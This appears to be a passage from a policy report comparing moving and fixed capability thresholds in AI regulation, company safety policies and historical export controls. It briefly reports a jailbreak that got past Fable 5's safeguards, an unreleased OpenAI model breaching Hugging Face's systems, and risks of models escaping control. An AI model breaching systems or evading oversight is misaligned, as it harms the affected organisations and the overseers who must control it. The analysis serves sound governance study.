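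Two provisions of the Code also depend on comparisons between models. A developer may assess a new model less thoroughly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The security commitment, meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. This second exemption is a fairly sensible availability test, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one.

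### State laws and federal proposals

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California thus sets the compute threshold but leaves each of these companies to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. The law does not forbid releasing a model that crosses a company's threshold.

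The law defines the harm that these frameworks must address in absolute terms. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

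SB 53 makes an exception for information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". This availability test is unusual because its baseline excludes other AI models. A developer can defend its model's advice on weapons by showing that a textbook gives the same advice, but not by showing that a free model does. This avoids risk creep, in which each release looks harmless compared with the last. The exception covers only information, so it would not seem to help the developer of a model that carries out attacks itself.

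In its findings, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening the smaller companies behind them. It also accepted that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

The annual review in SB 53 serves only the first of these aims. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier". It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this. Its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. Maldonado contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can change the number on its own.

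Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same exception for public information. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, a new state office will publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law.

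An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This meant the law would still apply when capabilities passed to cheaper models. Maldonado reports that the March amendments removed this clause, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The changes made New York's law more consistent with California's, but a developer that uses less than 10^26 operations to distil a dangerous model now appears to fall outside it.

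Illinois has since adopted the same compute threshold in its SB 315, and a federal version may follow. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, to collect comments before formally introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The draft keeps the figure of 10^26 and would have the head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2028. Large developers would also have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their protections were adequate. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably displace much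 of what California, New York and Illinois have passed.

Two other federal measures rely on testing. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require frontier developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, CIO Dive reported. The White House's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for certain developers to share models with the government before release, so that it can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability that a compute threshold would miss, but only in models that someone has chosen to test.

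### Two uses of export controls

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was explicitly relative. It placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control.

Kumar and Manning say the rule aimed to keep the lead in AI among the United States and its allies. An availability test suits that aim, because a government gains nothing by denying its rivals a model when they can download a better one. The test works much less well for preventing misuse, since a single open release would lift the controls on every weaker model, however dangerous. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody learned how the moving limit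 would work in practice.

Export controls returned in June 2026, this time against a single company. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two were versions of Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable 5 had extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both for all its customers.

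A failure of safeguards triggered the order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Officials were in effect applying an absolute threshold, because they treated Mythos's level of ability as too dangerous to be open to everyone, but they had not published one in advance. The order relied on the Commerce Department's authority over exports, but neither Gold nor Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* identifies the specific statute or regulation.

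Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. This is a good argument that Fable's safeguards were no worse than anyone else's, but it would show that the added risk was small only if the other models, once jailbroken, were as good at hacking as Mythos.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Nothing in Reuters' account of the letter suggests that officials had accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models or thought the country's defences had improved.

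OpenAI meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". If the government had published a threshold, both companies would have known beforehand what it was looking for, though this would not have settled whether Fable was dangerous.

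### How many models each rule would cover

One advantage of compute thresholds is that anyone can estimate how many models they will cover. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. They used these models to estimate how developers divide their compute between large and small models, then projected the pattern forward.

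They first estimated that the total compute used for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical data, with three times as much weight on the first. They assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that.

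Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of the compute, and each tenfold smaller size range used roughly a tenth as much as the one above it. The largest model used between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's total. They drew random models in each size range until they had used up the available compute, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives their median results.

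| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The first two columns include every model released so far, while the last includes only one year's releases. Among models released in 2028 alone, about 48 would pass 10^25 and 15 would be near the frontier. The fixed threshold would still cover about three times as many, and the gap widens every year.

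The stability of the last column follows almost directly from the assumptions. Suppose that the largest model takes 16 per cent of all training compute, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, and that the models within a factor of ten of it average 40 per cent of its size. Since these models share 90 per cent of the compute, their number is about:

0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14

Total compute doesn't appear in this calculation, so the number of models near the frontier is the same however fast spending grows. It would change if the industry became more or less concentrated. If the largest model took only 8 per cent of the compute, there would be about 28.

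Kumar and Manning checked the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the true counts fell within its 90 per cent intervals. For 2021, however, the median estimate was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the true number was 19. The intervals are also wide. The one for 2028 runs from 7 to 35, so a regulator that hired staff for 15 models might face twice as many.

The totals also differ from the number of models any one law would cover. Some models will never be sold in Europe or America, and some make images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model might create a new model that the rules cover.

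### Whether the definition should move

The main argument for a moving definition is that a fixed one would eventually cover many models that pose little risk. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, under a rule meant to cover only a handful. Developers of harmless models would pay for audits and reports, and regulators would have less time for the few that mattered. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the capability-based definition, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly.

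Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators could either narrow the scope of the rules or keep it wide, lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff. The second option weakens the argument based on the number of models, because 165 models are a problem only if each requires a lot of work. A short test for dangerous abilities might be feasible for all of them.

Moving definitions might also seem unfair to developers, who need to know which rules will apply before they start an expensive training run. Kumar and Manning describe a simple solution in which the regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, and for the next three months the rules cover any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. Developers would know the threshold in advance, though not what it would be a year later. A definition based on capabilities is harder to plan around, because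 nobody can be sure what a model can do until it is trained.

The case for a fixed definition rests on Toner's point about fixed-capability targets. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute level or from its position relative to the frontier. They cite figures showing that the compute used for leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest model would fall below a tenth of the frontier's compute in about 18 months. The rule would not cover a model of the same size released two years later, regardless of its capabilities.

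A fixed compute threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger either, because algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell as fast as it did for image recognition, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after two and a half years. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would then not cover new models that had the dangerous ability but were trained with less compute.

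So a regulator who wants to follow the frontier should raise the threshold over time, and one who wants to follow a fixed danger should lower it. Article 51 gives the Commission little guidance on which to do, because it directs the Commission both to take account of better algorithms, which would justify a lower threshold, and to reflect the state of the art, which suggests a higher one. California's annual review has a clearer aim, which is to follow the frontier. But if the Department of Technology recommended a higher threshold and the legislature adopted it, the law would cover fewer of the models behind the frontier that had worried the legislature.

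The two aims could have separate rules. A moving compute threshold would suit the most expensive duties, such as independent audits, because nobody yet knows what the newest models can do. A fixed list of dangerous abilities could apply to models of any size, with cheap tests to find out which models have them. Maldonado's proposal could serve both aims if the Center kept abilities on its list after they became common. But Maldonado also wants the category to stay small, which would require the Center to remove abilities as they spread.

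## Company policies that measure risk against competitors

California's SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide which abilities are too dangerous, so a great deal depends on companies' own safety policies. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues, in a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found that at least six of them referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta went further than Microsoft and Amazon, which said only that they compare a model with what is already available, which might include a rival's model.

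Few other industries reason this way. As Williams and colleagues point out, an aviation company could hardly persuade its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but only to require that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The closest precedent is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but these laboratories are strictly regulated.

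### The wording in 2025

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability. OpenAI may lower these safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at one of these levels without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy split safety experts. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

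Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024 and kept the new wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under that wording, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

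In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of protective measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower one about securing a model's weights against theft. Under that line, the company might accept weaker security for a model whose abilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

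Meta made the comparison part of its threshold. Under its February 2025 policy, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would reach the critical level, because a terrorist could use either. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

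### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy started from strong future protections, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause development whenever it could not keep risks acceptable, but it did not weaken any protection already in place.

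The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and wait if necessary. Anthropic makes no such promise if it lacks a clear lead and at least one close competitor cannot make that argument, saying only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises do not cover. The old exception dealt with much the same situation, so in practice the company has kept its freedom to act there.

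Anthropic has, however, made it harder to use marginal-risk arguments quietly. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and protections with competitors' in its regular risk report and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition covered both absolute and marginal risk. The Trust could request an external review of that edition but had not done so.

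Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They argue that keeping both the old promise and the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its added risk small even when it wasn't. They prefer a weaker policy that the company will follow to a stronger one that it won't, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

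OpenAI is rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework, for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the capability levels it had imagined in the framework. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, another unreleased model, might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking.

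OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes part of the new approach. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before public release. Reviewers judge whether the protections are enough for the model's own capabilities and access. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet these standards. The company does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 framework, so the competitor clause probably still stands.

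### What a company would have to establish

Before lowering its protections, a company would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the danger threshold, that the rival's protections were weaker, and that total risk would not rise meaningfully. Williams and colleagues found that no company's policy explains how the company would establish these things.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it was unsure whether the model needed them. OpenAI had full access to Astra but could say only that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied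 on a survey that was weak evidence. Companies have even less information about a rival's models, since the rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

A company that can't rule out a dangerous ability in its own model has a reason to add protections, but uncertainty about the same ability in a rival's model is no reason to remove them. To justify that, the company would need positive evidence that the rival's model is dangerous, which is a much higher standard than being unable to rule out the ability.

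Judging a rival's protections is no easier. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't discover all of them by prompting the model. Two companies may also get equally good results from different techniques, such as filtering requests and training the model to refuse. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's. Companies are also likely to be biased, because commercial pressure gives them a reason to believe that a rival is less careful than they are.

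Open-weight models largely avoid both problems, since any company can test them and any user can strip out their safeguards. But the company would still have to show that total risk would not rise. For misuse, that requires attackers to know that the unprotected model exists and what it can do. They must also be able to switch to it easily, which is doubtful for the largest open-weight models, and gain nothing from using both models together, although one might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

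Suppose that 1,000 people want help with an attack, and only 300 of them know about the unprotected model and can run it. The other 700 try a famous chatbot, which refuses. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards on the grounds that an equivalent model is already available, the number of people who can get help rises from 300 to 1,000.

The argument is even weaker for harms that nobody intends. Bad medical advice and damage to users' mental health increase with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company harms more people. Loss of control also becomes more likely with each risky model. If one such model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two escapes is nearly 2 per cent, and Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

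### How small increases add up

Companies could together cause risk creep even if they got every assessment right. Suppose each decision may add up to 5 per cent to the total risk at the time. If 15 decisions in a row each added the full 5 per cent, the total would more than double (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible unless a regulator or another body monitors the total.

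Standards could also fall suddenly if one careless company gave all its competitors grounds to relax at once. The least responsible developer would then set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is only a limited safeguard. If a rival blocked half of all dangerous requests, a company that had been blocking 99 per cent could drop to 51 per cent and still keep that promise, while letting through 49 times as many dangerous requests as before. Preventing this would depend on the condition that total risk must not rise meaningfully, which is the hardest condition to check.

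A company might hesitate for selfish reasons. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that has recognised a danger and protected against it would struggle to convince a court that the danger was unforeseeable. They compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

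### The companies' reply

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that costly protections achieve little when an equivalent model exists without them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that bears this burden while its competitors don't will have fewer resources for everything else, including safety research.

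Anthropic now argues more broadly that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. This is a serious objection to promising to pause even if others don't. It is a less persuasive reason to remove a safeguard that already works, because removing it would have to make the company much more competitive to justify the extra danger.

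The reply is most convincing for security against theft. A thief who wants a model with a certain capability can steal one from whichever company guards it least, so stronger security at one company may achieve little. The reply is also fairly convincing for misuse when the alternative model is well known, free and easy to run. Neither argument applies much to accidents or loss of control.

If no company wants to act alone, the obvious solution is a rule for everyone. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. OpenAI has also begun to argue for common rules. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Such a rule would provide grounds for action against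 a rival that was careless.

### Fixed thresholds still in use

Anthropic still uses two fixed thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. For the higher threshold, Anthropic considers whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world.

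The higher threshold does involve a comparison, but with a frozen baseline, the best AI of 2023, so competitors' later releases don't affect it.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

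A company can use a fixed capability threshold and still let part of its response depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3 for models past the lower threshold, whatever its competitors do. These include automated filters on dangerous requests, searches for jailbreaks and controls against theft. For models past the higher threshold, it promises protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses. It thinks such models would probably also need security that could stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. This is the most expensive protection, and Anthropic lists it only as a recommendation for the whole industry, so it still depends on what others do.

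Companies can also move or remove their fixed thresholds. Anthropic revised the definition of its novel weapons threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely. It has no threshold for hacking, although the same commentary found that hacking drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else.

OpenAI has a fixed threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither test compares the model with others. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra fit the definition, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security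 requirements.

That was not a permanent ban, and in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after finding that both were Critical for hacking. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

### Whether any company has used a competitor clause

No company is known to have lowered its protections under one of these clauses. Anthropic states in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". In June 2026, the company argued that other public models had weaknesses like those of Fable 5, but it was disputing a government order and did not claim a right to weaken its safeguards.

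Competitors have nevertheless influenced what companies promise. Anthropic gave other developers' behaviour as its main reason for the February rewrite. The rewrite weakened the company's plans for future models, and Anthropic made it without using the old exception.

Outsiders would also notice more easily if OpenAI reduced its safeguards because of a competitor, since OpenAI has promised to announce any such reduction. Under Meta's 2025 definition, Meta's model would not reach the critical level if Meta decided that a rival's model made the same catastrophe possible, so Meta might have nothing to announce.

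## Earlier technologies whose limits were raised or dropped

Governments were relaxing limits on older technologies long before AI companies wrote clauses for relaxing their safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) illustrates two of the main reasons. The Bureau decides which American goods need an export licence, partly by following the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls. It stopped controlling certain fluorine-based seals because officials had overestimated the danger. Testing had shown that the seals lacked the assumed resistance to heat and chemicals. The Bureau also stopped controlling a type of machine for etching computer chips because buyers could get one abroad, so control no longer worked.

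The third reason for raising or dropping a limit is that defences have improved enough to make the technology tolerable. Only this reason would support replacing a capability threshold with societal resilience.

### Supercomputers

During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of nearly all computers to communist countries, mainly to slow their work on nuclear weapons and code-breaking. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how personal computers undermined this policy, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them and officials couldn't track where they went. The government stopped restricting the first of these machines in January 1985 and concentrated on supercomputers. From 1991, it defined supercomputers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

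*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the later increases. The table's figures from 1996 onward are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date of decision | Speed above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
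| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

In 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), so many would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996. The government was following the market when it set the 2002 limit, which matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

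Goodman and colleagues had proposed a more careful method in a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They argued that an export limit makes sense only if some important military task requires a fast computer, a hostile country can carry out that task, and exporters can keep that country from getting one.

These conditions give the limit a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country already has or could get despite the controls. That speed depends on how small and numerous the machines are, how many resellers handle them, and whether owners can upgrade them without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to exceed 16,000 by the end of the decade. The ceiling is the speed needed for the least demanding military task that is still out of reach for that country. They found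 a group of weapons research tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield uses starting at about 10,000.

The floor rises every year, while the speed needed for a given task stays the same or falls as software improves, so more tasks fall below the floor over time. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS. Raising the limit above the speed a task needs doesn't make the task less dangerous.

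The Clinton administration relied on the study when it set the 1996 limits, and export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Congress's audit agency, GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), criticised both the study and the decision in *Export Controls* (1998). It found no empirical evidence for the claim that these computers had become uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had also been unable to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, because the government didn't collect the data systematically.

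The administration did not analyse the threat itself, and it ignored what scientists at the national laboratories already knew about using such computers to design nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy finished a study of that question in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed, and concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme the most. The House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that China had been using them in that programme.

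GAO also disputed that foreign suppliers had made the controls pointless. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and GAO's analysis suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS from abroad. But Goodman and colleagues worried mostly about American machines. They expected manufacturers to lose track of these about two years after a model went on sale, as owners replaced and resold their computers. Both could be right, in which case the United States was losing control partly through its own sales.

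A 1997 law required the president to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the first increase of 2001 lacked adequate justification, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reached a similar conclusion about the next one. That increase would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves, which suggests the old limit still had some effect.

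The argument that control had failed was stronger by 2006, when the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and set the limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) cites Chinese clusters, built by linking ordinary computers, that already ranked among the world's fastest systems. Still, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report did not fully cover the points the law required. By 2016 the limit had risen to 12.5 weighted teraflops.

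So control did become harder, but officials repeatedly raised the limit without properly assessing what they were giving up. They didn't argue that the country had become better at defending itself against the resulting weapons. The policy was later reversed when Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, rejected the "sliding scale" under which the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, although the 2025 Diffusion Rule brought back a moving comparison for AI models.

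### Encryption

Encryption limits usually depended on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while American customers could have 128-bit keys. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it limited how well people abroad could protect them.

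The United States relaxed its limits on encryption exports in stages, through three rules from the Bureau of Export Administration. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) stopped treating commercial encryption as a weapon. *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed keys of any length for banks in certain countries. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to private individuals and firms.

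By then the export controls had largely failed. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls were also hurting the people they were meant to protect, because American firms and their customers needed secure communications too.

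Some of that harm continued after the rules ended. To reach foreign customers, designers had built weak "export-grade" options into the protocols that protect web traffic, and many servers kept accepting them. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks that exploited these options, called FREAK, Logjam and DROWN.

In DROWN, an attacker records about 1,000 secure connections to a server and then contacts the same server about 40,000 times through an obsolete protocol with 40-bit keys. If the server uses one private key for both protocols, breaking the weak encryption lets the attacker decrypt one of the strong connections. The researchers did this in under eight hours on rented computers. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* reports that attacks of this general kind affected up to 37 per cent of trusted secure web servers in 2015, and that later scans found 16 per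 cent still open to DROWN.

Weak encryption has lasted even longer in radios. Police forces, railways and power companies use a radio standard called TETRA. One of its ciphers, TEA1, internally reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* reports that ETSI, the European body behind the standard, attributes the reduction to export rules. A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can search.

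Zetter, in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, points out that pipeline and electricity operators can't switch to the stronger TEA2 cipher because it is reserved for European emergency services. Adding a stronger cipher doesn't necessarily help either. The Hacker News (2025) reported that networks supporting several TETRA ciphers use the same network key for all of them, so an attacker who recovers the key through TEA1 can also read traffic encrypted with the stronger ciphers.

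A company that offers the public a weakened AI model, such as one that refuses questions about hacking, also denies help to some defenders. The harm should be easier to undo, because the company can update a model on its own servers overnight, while a radio may stay in service for decades. But while the restriction lasts, a hospital's engineers might get less help from the model than an attacker gets from a free one.

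### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could fluently continue a passage of text. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI had set no explicit threshold for how well a model had to write before it became too dangerous. Instead, it released successively larger versions, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

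*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned in the meantime. They watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. Researchers at Middlebury College showed they could retrain the model to write extremist propaganda. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, so the last release seemed to add little. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but warned against relying on it alone.

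Control over the model was also failing. In August 2019, Brown University researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own replica of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI lifted the limit mainly because this model looked less dangerous than the company had feared. That doesn't tell us much about better models, and nine months of watching public forums would probably miss a government that carefully hid its use of the model. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its later models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience from them. OpenAI had correctly predicted this kind of misuse, but it came later than feared.

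### Automated bug-finding

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often reveals a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) used this method to crash between a quarter and a third of the standard utilities on the systems they tested. Both attackers and defenders can use fuzzers, and good ones are free.

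Governments never set a capability limit for fuzzers. They came closest in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for making and running "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing details of vulnerabilities across borders, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure. They narrowed the control because it threatened to obstruct defenders, without requiring anyone to show that defences were already good enough.

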